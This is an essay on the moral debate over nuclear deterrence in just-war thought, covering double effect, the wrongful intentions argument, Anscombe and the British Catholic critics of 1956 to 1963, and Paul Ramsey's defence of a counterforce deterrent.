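# The conditional moral acceptance of nuclear deterrence, from Anscombe and Ramsey to forces built to refuse indiscriminate attacks

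## The problem of threatening what it would be wrong to do

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable harm in return. For much of the nuclear age that harm has included the destruction of the attacker's cities. Almost everyone in the just-war tradition, a body of Christian and later secular thought about when and how a state may fight, holds that destroying a city would be a great crime. It is much less clear whether a state may threaten that crime to prevent war, and philosophers and theologians have argued about this since the 1950s. The Catholic Church accepted deterrence in the early 1980s as a temporary step towards disarmament, and later popes have largely withdrawn that acceptance.

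### Two raids on one town

The just-war tradition has rules for going to war, such as having a just cause and exhausting peaceful alternatives, and rules for fighting one. Two of the rules for fighting matter most in the nuclear debate. Discrimination permits a belligerent to attack intentionally only combatants and military objects. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker aims it at civilians, or does not or cannot direct it at a military target. Proportionality forbids an attack whose unintended harm would outweigh the good the attacker expects from it. Michael Walzer defended both principles in *Just and Unjust Wars*, the book that started modern analytical just-war theory, according to *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar 2017).

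Bombs that hit military targets kill civilians too. The tradition handles those deaths with the principle of double effect, which holds that one may sometimes accept, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that one may never intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions: the act must be good or at least indifferent in itself; the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one; the good effect must not come about by means of the bad one; and the agent must have a proportionately grave reason for permitting the harm. Walzer adds that the agent must try to reduce the harm, even at some extra risk to himself.

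Suppose a bomber crew attacks an arms factory, knowing that some bombs will miss and kill about thirty people in the houses beside it. The factory is a legitimate target, and the deaths do nothing to further the crew's aim of stopping production. Under the principle of double effect, the crew may go ahead if the factory matters enough and no safer method would work. The next night the same crew bombs the houses themselves to break the town's morale, and thirty more people die. This time the plan depends on the deaths, and the raid would have achieved nothing if the houses had been empty. The crew has attacked civilians as a means to victory, which the principle of discrimination forbids, and on the traditional view no military advantage can justify that.

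Who counts as a civilian matters here. According to Tollefsen's *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence* (2022), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used double effect to separate murder from other killing in war, and took the innocent to be those who neither fight nor supply fighters with the means to fight. This definition excludes workers in a shell factory but includes their children next door.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an attacker intends civilian deaths or only foresees them. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, considers an army that uses small nuclear weapons on a European battlefield and kills large numbers of people in nearby towns. Some say that by choosing to fight with such a weapon, the army aims at those deaths. Others say it does not intend them, because the attack would have served the army just as well had no civilians been there. The Catholic scholar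 O'Brien, in *Just-War Doctrine in a Nuclear Context*, doubts that ordinary commanders can make sense of the distinction at all. He treats discrimination as a relative rule, which requires a belligerent to concentrate on military objectives and keep civilian damage proportionate. Yet even with this looser rule, he condemns attacks on cities as such.

### What deterrence threatens

O'Brien describes a deterrent as consisting of a capability and the will to use it. Weapons have little effect on an enemy who believes nobody would ever fire them. The losses he expects depend on where the weapons are aimed. City targeting, which strategists call countervalue because it threatens what the enemy values, aims them at his population. Counterforce targeting aims them at his military forces, such as missile sites, airfields and troop concentrations.

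Actual policy has often fallen between the two. By the early 1980s American officials were saying that they did not target civilian populations "as such". They aimed instead at what they thought the Soviet leadership valued most: its political and military control, its armed forces and the industry that would sustain a war. O'Brien calls this a new kind of countervalue strategy and concedes that its results might be close to those of attacking the cities directly.

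In terms of the two raids, counterforce resembles the attack on the factory and city targeting resembles the attack on the houses. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) gives a good argument that double effect cannot justify a threat against cities, even if the state that makes it sincerely wants nobody to die. If the enemy disperses his people into the countryside or builds a missile defence, the state has to find a way to reach them anyway. The plan works only while civilians remain in danger, so the danger to them is part of the means. A state that threatened only missile silos would not need civilians to be in danger, so it would not have this reason to object if the enemy moved every silo into a desert.

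### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the best-known moral argument against nuclear deterrence is short:

1. Attacking cities is wrong.
2. What it is wrong to do, it is wrong to intend, even conditionally.
3. Nuclear deterrence needs a conditional intention to attack cities.
4. So nuclear deterrence is wrong.

A conditional intention is a settled intention to do something if a stated event occurs, in this case an enemy attack. McMahan, who rejects the argument, thinks it is probably the most widely accepted moral objection to deterrence. His statement of it is a little broader and covers any use of nuclear weapons that a state must threaten in order to maintain deterrence and that would violate the principle of discrimination or proportionality.

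Few people dispute the first step, that mass killing with nuclear weapons is wrong, but McMahan quotes a bishop of London who seemed to think such killing could be morally acceptable "in a fallen world".

The second step is usually called the wrongful intentions principle, a name from Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Kavka remarks that philosophers find the principle so obvious that they rarely argue for it, and he supplies some reasons. If a man's murder plan fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think him as bad as a murderer. If he had changed his mind instead, we would say that he had corrected a fault, which implies that there was a fault to correct. We also tend to treat an intention as the beginning of the act. In Tollefsen's example, a student who intends to cheat in an exam has done wrong even if the college cancels the exam.

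None of this seems to change when the intention is conditional. Kavka imagines someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult, and fails to kill him only because the neighbour stays polite. Tollefsen reports a closer parallel from three Catholic philosophers who defended the argument in the 1980s. A bank robber sincerely hopes that no guard will appear, but intends to shoot the guard if one does. Like the nuclear state, he would much prefer never to act on his intention. However, the state forms its intention in order to prevent the occasion for acting on it, whereas the robber does not form his in order to keep the guard away. Much of the later dispute is about whether this difference matters morally.

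The argument against deterrence also depends on why wrongful intentions are wrong. If they are wrong because they make the wrongful act more likely, McMahan points out, the argument becomes a calculation of probabilities. That calculation could favour deterrence, since the intention to retaliate may make nuclear war less likely overall. If they are wrong because they corrupt the people who have them, the argument treats the people who run the policy as its victims. McMahan finds it hard to believe that nuclear deterrence is wrong because of the harm it does to President Reagan or Mrs Thatcher. The argument can stand on its own only if the intention is wrong in itself, whatever its consequences.

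The third step is the claim that a bluff would not be enough for deterrence. The argument needs this claim because a person can threaten what he does not intend. Someone who bluffs has already decided not to carry out the threat, so the wrongful intentions principle does not rule out bluffing, although the bluff is still a lie.

### Four ways out

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. Those who have resisted it have gone in four directions.

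Some hold that a nuclear force need not threaten cities, because some uses of nuclear weapons are permissible. O'Brien's examples are strikes on tanks advancing through open country and on a missile base in remote Siberia. He thinks that a state should threaten only what it could rightly do, and he wants a counterforce deterrent designed to meet that standard. He acknowledges that commanders might lose control of the war, that fallout might kill enormous numbers of people, and that the enemy might see a good counterforce arsenal as preparation for a first strike. He answers that there is no alternative, which is a reason to try the policy but not evidence that it would work. McMahan argues that, in almost every realistic case, a limited nuclear threat is frightening because the war might not stay limited. If so, the threat of a discriminate attack deters because it carries the risk of indiscriminate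 ones.

It may be possible to deter without intending to carry out the threat. A government could bluff, leave the decision open, or keep the arsenal while making clear that it has no plans to use it, which Dworkin calls mere possession. An enemy facing a few thousand warheads might not risk finding out whether moral scruples would prevent their use. The objections are practical. The secret could leak, and a party in a democracy could hardly campaign on a promise to bluff. O'Brien adds that a military establishment cannot run on a pretence, because keeping weapons ready to fire already commits it to a credible intention to fire them.

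Another response rejects the second step. Kavka argues that forming an intention can be right even if carrying it out would be wrong, when forming it prevents the disaster. His argument does not change the judgement on the would-be murderer and the bank robber, because it makes an exception only for intentions meant to prevent the circumstances in which they would be carried out.

The last response is to accept the premises and concede that something in deterrence is wrong, without demanding that the state end it today. This is conditional acceptance, the judgement that deterrence is tolerable only for a time and only while stated conditions hold.

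### Approving and tolerating

Conditional acceptance depends on the distinction between approving a thing and tolerating it, which moral theology takes more seriously than ordinary speech does. To approve a thing is to judge it good, or at least permissible, so that a person may go on doing it with a clear conscience. Tolerating it means judging it bad but leaving it in place for now, because removing it at once would do greater harm. For example, a government may tolerate a vice without approving of it, leaving it legal because policing it would do more harm than the vice does. Moral theology keeps the two judgements apart because it holds certain prohibitions to be absolute, which they could not be if having good reason to put up with an evil made it permissible. The doctrine of double effect draws a similar distinction in one traditional wording that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy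 reproduces, which says that the agent may permit the bad effect but may not positively will it.

The distinction matters in practice because a state could keep a deterrent indefinitely if the Church approved of it, but must be working to give up one that the Church merely tolerates. O'Brien describes continued, serious efforts at arms control as, in effect, a condition of that toleration.

The vice that the government leaves alone, however, is other people's, whereas a nuclear state that tolerates its own conditional intention is tolerating its own wrongdoing. McMahan discusses an attempt by the philosopher Barrie Paskins to make sense of this. In Paskins's example, a man is having an affair with a woman who might kill herself if he left. Paskins says the affair is wrong but ending it abruptly would also be wrong, so the man must withdraw with care. The comparison has some force for anyone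 who thinks that circumstances can soften the rule against adultery, but less for someone who thinks the rule against intending to kill the innocent is absolute. Tollefsen says the Church's moral absolutes bind always and everywhere, and are not ideals to reach eventually. Anyone who wants to keep both the absolute rule and the toleration must find something to tolerate other than the intention itself. One candidate is the continued existence of the weapons while a state dismantles them, though it then matters a good deal whether anybody still means to fire them.

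### Who would carry out the order

The discussion so far has attributed intentions to "the state" as if it had one mind. In practice, a leader gives a launch order and another person or a machine, here called the executor, carries it out.

The people who would carry out a launch order matter to the argument because they may hold the conditional intention even when their leader does not. Suppose a president has privately resolved never to attack a city. McMahan observes that the policy still requires subordinates who would fire on command, since an enemy would soon discover a bluff that ran through every rank. The armed forces must therefore select these people partly for their willingness to obey, and train them to launch. On McMahan's view, they have the intention that the argument condemns. Dworkin denies this, arguing that they intend to obey their superiors, which involves giving up some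 autonomy, as all military service does. That description is easier to accept for a supply clerk than for a missile crew, whose obedience, if the order comes, consists in launching the missiles.

Strategists have usually worried that the executor of a retaliatory threat might hesitate. Kavka notes their remedy for a defender whose threats nobody believes, which is to give control of the retaliation to people known to be eager to punish or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. A defender could instead choose or build a refusing executor, one disposed or built not to carry out an indiscriminate attack even under orders. Its refusal would not excuse a leader who still intended to burn a city, because under the wrongful intentions principle such an intention is wrong whether or not it is carried out. But the leader could not order such an attack with any hope of success, and an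 enemy who knew this might stop fearing for his cities while still fearing for his missile silos.

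## Anscombe and the British Catholic case against the deterrent, 1956 to 1963

The argument against deterrence starts from the claim that attacking cities is wrong. This was not obvious to everyone in 1950s Britain, since its own air force had bombed German cities for years. Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher at Oxford, took up the question in 1956, when the university proposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman, who as president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

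Anscombe told the university that she would oppose Truman's degree, and its supporters came in large numbers to vote it through. By her account, the dons at St John's College heard only that "the women are up to something in Convocation", the university's assembly, and that they must go and vote them down. She reports that the speaker for the degree called the bombing a mistake, pointed out that Truman had not acted alone, and treated it as one episode in his career. She thought this defence would not have been well received at Nuremberg. She then had a pamphlet printed, priced at one shilling.

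### Murder, whatever it prevents

Anscombe (1956) rests her case in *Mr. Truman's Degree* on the principle that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. She agrees that, given the Allies' aims, the atomic bombs probably saved a huge number of lives, because the Allies would otherwise have invaded Japan. She adds that the Allies had themselves created this choice by insisting on unconditional surrender when the Japanese wanted to negotiate. But her principle would condemn the bombing even if there had been no other way to end the war. Her opponents asked whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people, or a million. She mocks the question without answering it, so the pamphlet offers little to a reader who thinks that large enough numbers can outweigh the prohibition.

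Anscombe also argues that the rule against killing civilians still binds a country whose enemy has broken it, unlike the Queensberry Rules of boxing, which nobody promises to keep once his opponent has abandoned them. Britain had taken roughly the opposite view in 1939, when President Roosevelt asked the warring nations not to attack civilians and the British agreed with a reservation in case the Germans did. If she is right, an enemy's destruction of London would not make it permissible to destroy Moscow, and threatening to destroy cities is threatening murder, even in retaliation.

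Anscombe uses "innocent" to mean "not harming", regardless of personal blame. A conscript who hates the war is a legitimate target while he is under arms, even when he is asleep in his tent, because his role is to fight. He becomes innocent once he surrenders, and a farmer is innocent even if the troops eat his wheat.

In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) words the test a little differently. The people attacked must be "engaged in an objectively unjust proceeding" that the attacker has a right to stop, most commonly an unjust attack on him. On its face, this wording would also protect soldiers who fight on the just side, which the pamphlet's definition does not. The difference matters little for attacks on cities, because the children, the sick and the old are innocent under both versions.

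Anscombe insists that rulers and their soldiers may *choose* to kill enemies who fight on. Some Christians held that a soldier may shoot so long as he does not intend the enemy's death. She thinks anyone who can fool himself in this way will end up justifying anything. Only a private person defending himself must not aim to kill. In her account of war, double effect therefore applies only to the deaths of the innocent.

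### How pacifism leads to unlimited war

Anscombe thinks pacifism is false, because societies need law and law sometimes needs force. She also makes the more unusual claim that pacifism helps to bring about massacres by influencing people who do not accept it. Pacifists teach that all killing in war is wicked. Most people who hear this respect it as an ideal but believe that their country must sometimes fight. They conclude that they have already compromised with evil by fighting, and because they no longer distinguish between killing soldiers and killing anyone else, they see no reason to spare cities. Anscombe compares them to a man who says that absolute honesty would mean owning no property, regrets that he cannot live up to it, and continues to swindle people.

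People do reason like this, and the bishop whom McMahan quotes as apparently excusing nuclear killing "in a fallen world" may have been one of them. Anscombe claims only that pacifism had "a great share" in making people forget the law against killing the innocent, but even this is weak as history. Her evidence is mostly things she has heard people say, and she does not show how large the share was. She herself attributes the Allied bombing of cities largely to hatred and the demand for unconditional surrender. She also holds that Henry V massacred more civilians than Napoleon did, and Henry lived five centuries before pacifism became a considerable movement in England, so commanders evidently do not need its influence to massacre civilians.

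### Double-think about double effect

Anscombe wanted to know why Catholics, who had not forgotten that law, were so little troubled by it. She thought they had learned to misuse the principle of double effect, which she considered indispensable. Suppose that someone innocent will die unless I do a wicked thing. If I am as answerable for what I foresee as for what I intend, I murder him by refusing, and I can no longer treat any act as absolutely forbidden. I can only weigh one evil against another. Double effect distinguishes what I intend from what I foresee, so I can refuse without being a murderer.

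The abuse, she argues, comes from a mistaken idea of intention. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers and theologians had tended to treat intention as an interior act that a person could produce at will. On that view, you can make any deed lawful by "making a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to be doing. A servant may hold the ladder for his burglar master if he tells himself that he is only trying to keep his job. A devout bomber may direct his intention at victory and count the deaths below him as accidental. Anscombe knew a Catholic boy whose schoolmaster had told him it was an accident that the victims were in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

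Anscombe replies that a person who chooses to do one thing in order to achieve another intends that means, whatever he says to himself. The philosopher Rachael Wiseman reads Anscombe's best-known book, *Intention*, as a product of the dispute over Truman, and one of its examples illustrates the same point. A man takes money to pump water into a house, knowing that the water is poisoned and that his employer wants it pumped for that reason. He cannot say that he intends only to earn his wages, since pumping poisoned water is how he earns them.

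### Does the line hold?

In the pamphlet, Anscombe permits the careful bombing of a munitions factory, even though it is certain to kill some innocent people, but she says that carelessness about the possibilities would turn it into murder. As a possible example, she prints a letter from a Dutch correspondent, who wrote that the British had bombed the dykes of Zeeland and drowned hundreds of people. She says the aim was to trap some retreating Germans.

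Windass (1963), in *Double Think and Double Effect*, agrees that Catholics had abused the principle of double effect but doubts that its rules could stop them. His example is the raid of July 1943 that turned the centre of Hamburg into a furnace. A defender can argue that the raid met each of the traditional conditions: the airmen intended to weaken the German war effort, the damage to the buildings did this independently of any harm to the 70,000 civilians who "accidentally" happened to be there, and the raid might have saved many lives by shortening the war. Windass finds something silly in the fact that such a case can be argued.

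He traces the trouble to the cases for which theologians devised the rules. In sixteenth-century Spain they were reassuring overly scrupulous people, such as a student aroused by his set text, the Latin poet Martial, or a girl who knew that young men would look at her if she walked down the street. Neither intended the bad result in any ordinary sense. The theologians then added the man who kills in self-defence. In ordinary speech, such a man may well intend to kill his attacker, so they needed a special sense of "intend" in which he does not, and a bomber can use that sense too.

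Anscombe's answer about Hamburg is that an attacker can sometimes destroy what he wants to destroy only by targeting something that includes large numbers of innocent people, and then he cannot claim that they died by accident. This fits area bombing, in which planners marked out whole districts to bomb. It might also fit a nuclear strike on a barracks in the middle of a town. But her answer goes further than the rule about means, because somebody has to judge when a target has grown so large that the people inside it are part of it. Windass argues that such decisions always depend on direct judgement, which the system only helps to focus. He is probably right about borderline cases. But Anscombe borrows Dr Johnson's remark that twilight does not prevent us from telling day from night, and dropping a hydrogen bomb on a city is clearly not a borderline case.

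Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, uses Anscombe's own theory of intention to argue against her. In *Intention*, Anscombe holds that an act is intentional if we can ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason. The agent can refuse the question by saying that he did not know he was doing it, or that it was involuntary. A man bombing a munitions factory cannot say he did not know he was also bombing the civilians beside it. Dumitrescu concludes that he kills them intentionally, and that killing them is as much a means to his end as destroying the factory. Anyone who accepts this must either permit some intentional killing of civilians or condemn practically all war. Permitting such killing would remove the first step of the argument against deterrence.

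The conclusion does not follow. Perhaps the bomber cannot disown the deaths, but knowing that they will happen does not make them a means. The poisoner's employer is paying for the poison, whereas the civilians' deaths contribute nothing to the destruction of the factory. Dumitrescu accepts this earlier in his article, where he says that the raid could succeed if nobody were nearby. He also rejects another philosopher's version of the argument by asking whether a man who quits his job, knowing that he will probably starve, intends to starve. One can ask the same about the bomber. Dumitrescu does show that the "Why?" test, as he states it, is not enough to separate intended deaths from merely foreseen ones, so Anscombe also needs to ask whether the deaths serve the plan.

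### What Anscombe condemned

In her two texts, Anscombe condemns the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the area bombing of cities as murder, without exceptions, but she does not condemn every use of a nuclear weapon. She says that the protest over Truman's degree was not a gesture against atomic bombs, and that the men who make weapons for massacring cities would commit massacres with other bombs if they did not have those weapons. She objected to honouring Truman because people can share the guilt of a bad action by praising it.

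Anscombe says much less about deterrence, giving only a few lines of the pamphlet to those who commend stockpiling atomic weapons because fear of them will prevent war. She quotes Isaiah on making "a covenant with death" and sees no good ground for hoping that this fear will prevent war "for any long period of time". That is a prediction, and it is no objection to a deterrent that worked for only twenty years. She also makes a moral judgement, that the people responsible for city-destroying weapons "have them because they are murderous", but she does not argue for it.

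*War and Murder* goes further in its last sentence. Anscombe writes that those who think they must be prepared to wage a war with Russia that involves deliberately massacring cities must be prepared to tell God that they broke his law because they did not believe his promises. This condemns a resolve to massacre, and is the closest she comes to the wrongful intentions principle. She does not discuss bluffing, or keeping the weapons with no plan to use them. She also does not object to deterrence as such. She says that Finland was still free at least partly because its "posture of military preparedness" would have made it hard to subdue. The Finns were threatening only to fight an invading army.

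### From use to readiness

*War and Murder* appeared in *Nuclear Weapons and Christian Conscience*, a 1961 collection edited by Walter Stein, and the other contributors extended the argument to deterrence. The fullest contemporary account of their case is *Catholics against the Bomb* (Kenny, 1961), a sympathetic review by the priest and philosopher Anthony Kenny. Kenny reports that Stein's introduction called deterrence wicked for what it risks and, separately, for what it intends, since it involves a conditional willingness to start a war of annihilation. In Kenny's account, Robert Markus then argued that nuclear war is murderous because it necessarily means killing non-combatants indiscriminately. Keeping the hydrogen bomb as a deterrent involves an intention to use it in that way in certain circumstances, so Markus concluded that both the intention and the Western alliance policy that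 requires it are criminal.

One objection was that a hydrogen bomb could have a legitimate use, for instance against a fleet at sea, so a state may make and own one. Stein and Markus replied that one might as well defend the sale of contraceptives because buyers could melt them down into balls for their children, a comparison that only Catholics of the time would have found decisive. Their reply works against a state that aims its bombs at cities and mentions the fleet when challenged, but not against one that aims them only at fleets, which is the sort of deterrent the American theologian Paul Ramsey set out to defend.

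The possibility that governments were bluffing was harder to deal with. The contributors answered that citizens cannot know whether their governments are lying, and that Western politicians had attacked Hiroshima and never repudiated the attack. Kenny thought this answer insufficient, because fear of retaliation might well keep a government from meaning its threats even if scruples did not. He also argued that anyone who objects that a bluff is too risky has given up the absolute prohibition for a calculation of probabilities. Whether a risk is acceptable then depends on its purpose, just as driving that would be criminal in someone out for pleasure may be praiseworthy in an ambulance driver.

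Anscombe's account of intention does not show that a government intends to fire on cities just because it prepares to. A government that keeps missiles pointed at cities, trains crews and rehearses the launch, while telling itself that it would never fire, seems to be doing what the bomber does when he makes a little speech to himself about what he intends. But the bomber is already bombing when he makes his speech, and that act settles what he is doing. Before any order comes, the same preparations fit a government that means to fire, one that is bluffing and one that has not made up its mind, so they are good evidence of an intention to fire but do not amount to one.

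Kenny found a better argument in a letter to the Catholic weekly *The Tablet*. The letter argued that a leader who is bluffing still needs subordinates who would fire, a point McMahan later made too. It held that their readiness is itself an immoral intention, so no government may require it and no citizen may support a policy that requires it. According to The New York Review of Books, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez later made the same point about the crews of Polaris submarines.

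Wharton (1962), in *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff*, thought Western governments had probably not decided what they would do after a Soviet attack, since massive retaliation would only bring further attacks. They were at fault for not having resolved against it, but that is a different fault from intending it. The crews, however, had to be ready to retaliate at a moment's notice. American bombers with hydrogen bombs were in the air at all times, and missile crews stood by weapons almost certainly aimed at ordinary Russian cities. It seemed to Wharton "psychologically impossible" to be this ready to do something without positively intending to do it.

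At an Official Secrets trial in February 1962, Pat Pottle, one of the protesters who had invaded a nuclear base, asked Air Commodore Magill, a prosecution witness, whether he would press a button that he knew would annihilate people. Magill replied on oath, "If the circumstances demanded it, I would." Stein, in *The Council and the Bomb*, thought this answer contained the essence of nuclear deterrence.

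Magill's answer is evidence only of his own intentions. Another officer might pass every drill and still have resolved to refuse a real order to fire. This seems possible, though Wharton would disagree. The officer's resolve would not be one of Anscombe's "little speeches," which do not change what a person does, because he would in fact not fire. He would be deceiving his commanders, but he would not intend a massacre. Commanders carrying out the policy, however, could not knowingly employ him. They would have to look for officers who, like Magill, were willing to fire.

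### Those who serve

Markus concluded that a Christian in Britain must refuse military service. He argued that anyone who takes part in modern war in any way is responsible for everything in it that has not been clearly and publicly ruled out beforehand. Kenny found this far too broad, since it would make a man who spent the Second World War sweeping mines responsible for the bombing of German civilians. Kenny thought that a recruit who firmly meant to confine himself to legitimate fighting might do no wrong. Anscombe allowed that a private man must sometimes leave it to his government to judge the causes of a war, but said that anyone who joins in destroying a city cannot use obedience as an excuse.

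Peter Geach, Anscombe's husband, wrote a chapter arguing that Catholics should not leave it to Church authorities to decide whether they must refuse to take part. In Kenny's summary, a man who approved of everything his own bishop had not condemned would have gone into an unjust war under Henry V and into schism under Henry VIII. National Service conscripts of the late 1950s had faced the question with little guidance from the Church. *PAX*, Flessati's (1991) history of a small Catholic peace society, records that some of them wrote to the society each year for advice. The Church had made no unequivocal statement in support of conscientious objectors, and even sympathetic priests were nervous about being publicly associated with the cause.

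The collection also reached Vice-Admiral Sir Peter Gretton, a Catholic who had helped to prepare Christmas Island for the British hydrogen bomb tests of 1957. In a published exchange with Stein (Gretton and Stein 1964, *Correspondence*), he admitted that he found the arguments hard to dispute and that, if they were right, every Catholic officer in the navy and the air force ought to resign. But he felt that there must be a flaw, and suggested that the intention was a good one, to deter the horrors of nuclear war. Stein replied that Gretton was confusing intention with motive. Anscombe's poisoner could say that he wanted the money for his children, but he would still intend to pump the poison. Stein also asked whether the deterrent made any sense without officers and men ready to carry out its threats, and said that Gretton's answer would be most valuable.

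### War or subjection

Gretton's more powerful objection was that if Britain and its allies took this advice and gave up nuclear weapons, the West would eventually surrender and Christians would be "quickly back in the catacombs". He believed that the weapons had saved the world from Communist domination, a third world war or perhaps both. Many Catholics described the choice as one between two evils, and thought Communism the greater.

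Stein and Geach answered that this confuses moral evil, which people do, with evil that they suffer. Embracing Communism would be a moral evil, but nobody was proposing that. The danger was the loss of political freedom, which is an evil suffered, and one may never do wrong, such as commit murder, to avoid suffering, however dreadful. The Bishop of Salford objected that governments have a duty to defend what their citizens have entrusted to them. Stein had agreed that a government must give its subjects the greatest possible protection, but, as Kenny put it, the duty extends only to lawful means. A police chief also has a duty to protect people, but he may not hang an innocent man, even if that is the only way to stop a deadly riot.

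The answer is consistent but demanding. Unlike a martyr, who accepts suffering only for himself, a government that disarms accepts it on behalf of millions of people, many of whom do not share Anscombe's trust that God will preserve the Church. If disarmament made war more likely, some of them would die in it. Stein thought that the predictions on either side roughly cancelled out, but his position did not depend on this.

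Wharton doubted that they cancelled out. In 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, he wrote that he had never seen convincing evidence of a danger of accidental nuclear war. He also thought a calculated surprise attack unlikely to succeed, and expected fear of the consequences to restrain even irrational statesmen. Gretton later saw the Cuban crisis as a promising precedent, though it could as easily be a cause for alarm. Gretton hoped for gradual arms control instead of unilateral disarmament. *Nuclear Deterrents (1963)*, an essay in the journal *Blackfriars*, challenged hopes of that kind. It argued that neither side would run the military risks of disarming together unless it both feared what its forces were designed to do and felt the injustice of it.

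Both sides of this exchange mostly assumed that the choice was between the existing deterrent and none, but Wharton saw two other possibilities. A state could keep a stock of weapons with nobody ready to launch them, or it could have operators who intended to fire only at legitimate targets. In either case, an enemy might be unwilling to gamble that his cities were safe. If such a deterrent was justifiable, the government was obliged to adopt it and citizens to press for it, however unlikely they were to succeed. Anyone who wanted to condemn all nuclear deterrence would have to find something wrong with a force whose operators had no immoral intention.

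## Ramsey's defence of a just deterrent, 1961 to 1973

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist who taught Christian ethics at Princeton, tried to design a deterrent whose operators would fire only at legitimate targets, an idea Wharton had mentioned but not developed. He agreed with Anscombe that nobody may kill the innocent as a means to an end, but he did not accept that nuclear deterrence requires a willingness to do so. He spent much of the 1960s working out what a just deterrent would threaten and why an enemy would fear it.

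In *War and the Christian Conscience* (1961), his first book on the subject, Ramsey asked how anyone could conduct a modern war justly. He developed his account of deterrence in *The Limits of Nuclear War* (1963) and *Again, the Justice of Deterrence* (1965), and reprinted both in *The Just War* (1968). An essay in the magazine *Providence* credits the 1961 and 1968 books with starting the modern recovery of just-war thinking, after more than three and a half centuries without a scholarly theological volume on it. Ramsey also closely read nuclear strategists, including Herman Kahn, Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter, and argued with them in their own terms.

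### The police patrol on the Jericho road

Ramsey derived the whole ethics of war from the commandment to love one's neighbour, which many Christians took to apply only between individuals. His favourite text was the parable of the Good Samaritan, who cares for a traveller whom robbers have beaten and left by the road. In an early book Ramsey quoted with approval a writer who supposed that if Jesus had arrived a little sooner, he would have helped the traveller fight off the robbers. In *The Just War* Ramsey argued that the innkeeper who stays solvent enough to give the Samaritan credit is also doing a work of charity, and so is anyone who serves in a police patrol on the Jericho road. He reasoned that it may therefore also be a work of charity to defend by force the society that pays for the patrol.

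The robber is a neighbour too, so love permits only as much force as will protect his victim. Enemy civilians threaten nobody, so the reason for using force does not apply to them. In *The Vatican Council on Modern War* (1966), Ramsey says that even in war we may never directly kill anyone who is "not the bearer of the force" we have to oppose. He treats the principle of double effect as a guide to how love should act when protecting one neighbour will endanger another.

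Ramsey's derivation shows that the ordinary justification for force does not cover killing the innocent, but it does not show that no other justification could. Someone who loved all neighbours equally might still decide to kill one innocent person to save ten. Ramsey himself had no doubt that such killing is always wrong. In a passage that Pavlischek (2010) quotes from *The Just War*, he says that one does not "calculate a prudent number of babies to be murdered", whatever good might come of it. One must, however, calculate how many people will die as a side effect of an attack on military forces.

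This strictness separated Ramsey from Reinhold Niebuhr, the most influential Protestant ethicist of the previous generation. Niebuhr thought opposing evil in a sinful world always involves some evil means, and someone who believes this can accept a threat against cities as a regrettable necessity. Ramsey thought a just war is one that love requires, so he could not defend a deterrent as a lesser evil and had to find one that involved no intention to murder.

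### Babies on the bumpers

Ramsey's best-known argument against city targeting compares it to tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Ramsey says that this would be no way to regulate traffic, even if it prevented every death on American roads over a holiday weekend, because it uses the babies as a mere means of restraining the drivers.

Defenders of deterrence usually point out that it has worked and that nobody has died. Both could be true of tying babies to car bumpers to prevent reckless driving, and the practice would still seem monstrous. Michael Walzer, who quotes Ramsey's analogy in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), replies that people in a targeted city are not captives. They go to work and bring up their children much as they would if they were not targeted, which helps to explain why deterrence is so easy to live with. But the traffic scheme would be little better if the babies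 slept comfortably throughout. Nuclear deterrence is also worse in one respect, because a baby on a bumper would die in an accident that nobody wanted, whereas a state that threatens cities says that it will kill the children itself.

The analogy also raises a problem for Ramsey's own deterrent. In the analogy, it is wrong to restrain people by endangering the innocent, even if no one intends to kill them. Ramsey's deterrent also relies on endangering the innocent.

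### What the enemy would fear

Ramsey began with threats that a state could rightly carry out, and added further sources of fear in case an enemy needed them.

The simplest deterrent in Ramsey's account is the prospect of losing armed forces. At various times he defended using small nuclear weapons against invading armies, and larger ones against nuclear installations, conventional bases and isolated economic targets. Each attack would also have to be proportionate, and he did not expect all of them to be. An enemy who invades to gain territory has little reason to start if his army will not survive to hold it. The state threatens an attack on military forces and intends exactly that attack if the enemy invades, so the argument about wrongful intentions gives no grounds for condemning this threat.

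An enemy might be willing to sacrifice his army, however, so Ramsey's next source of deterrence is the civilian deaths that even a legitimate attack would cause. A full-scale nuclear exchange confined to military targets would kill enormous numbers of people living near them, and Ramsey thought this prospect would be enough to deter. The state still threatens and intends to attack only military forces. But it truthfully tells the enemy that such an attack would also kill civilians nearby, and much of the deterrence comes from his fear for them.

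These deaths might be out of all proportion to the target. Suppose destroying a missile base would kill two million people in the town beside it, and the base is not worth two million lives. Ramsey argues that the state may sometimes threaten the attack anyway, because the threat is meant to preserve peace, which is worth much more than the base. In his words, "the threat of something disproportionate is not always a disproportionate threat". Walzer allows that this may be right but says that it leaves the proportionality rule with no effect, since a state could then threaten any number of deaths as long as it did not aim at the people who would die.

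The argument also brings back the problem Ramsey was trying to avoid. If attacking the base would be wrong, the wrongful intentions principle forbids intending to attack it, just as it forbids intending to bomb the town. So the state must either have a wrongful intention or be bluffing, even though it is threatening a military target.

In case fear of these side effects is not enough, Ramsey also appeals to the nature of the weapons themselves. A missile that can destroy an airfield can also destroy a city. The state may sincerely declare that it would attack only military forces, but the enemy "can never be quite certain" that it would keep to this "in the fury or the fog of war". Ramsey draws on the strategist Bernard Brodie's point that nobody needs to threaten anything with nuclear weapons, because their existence is enough. The enemy fears for his cities even though the state neither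 threatens them nor intends to attack them.

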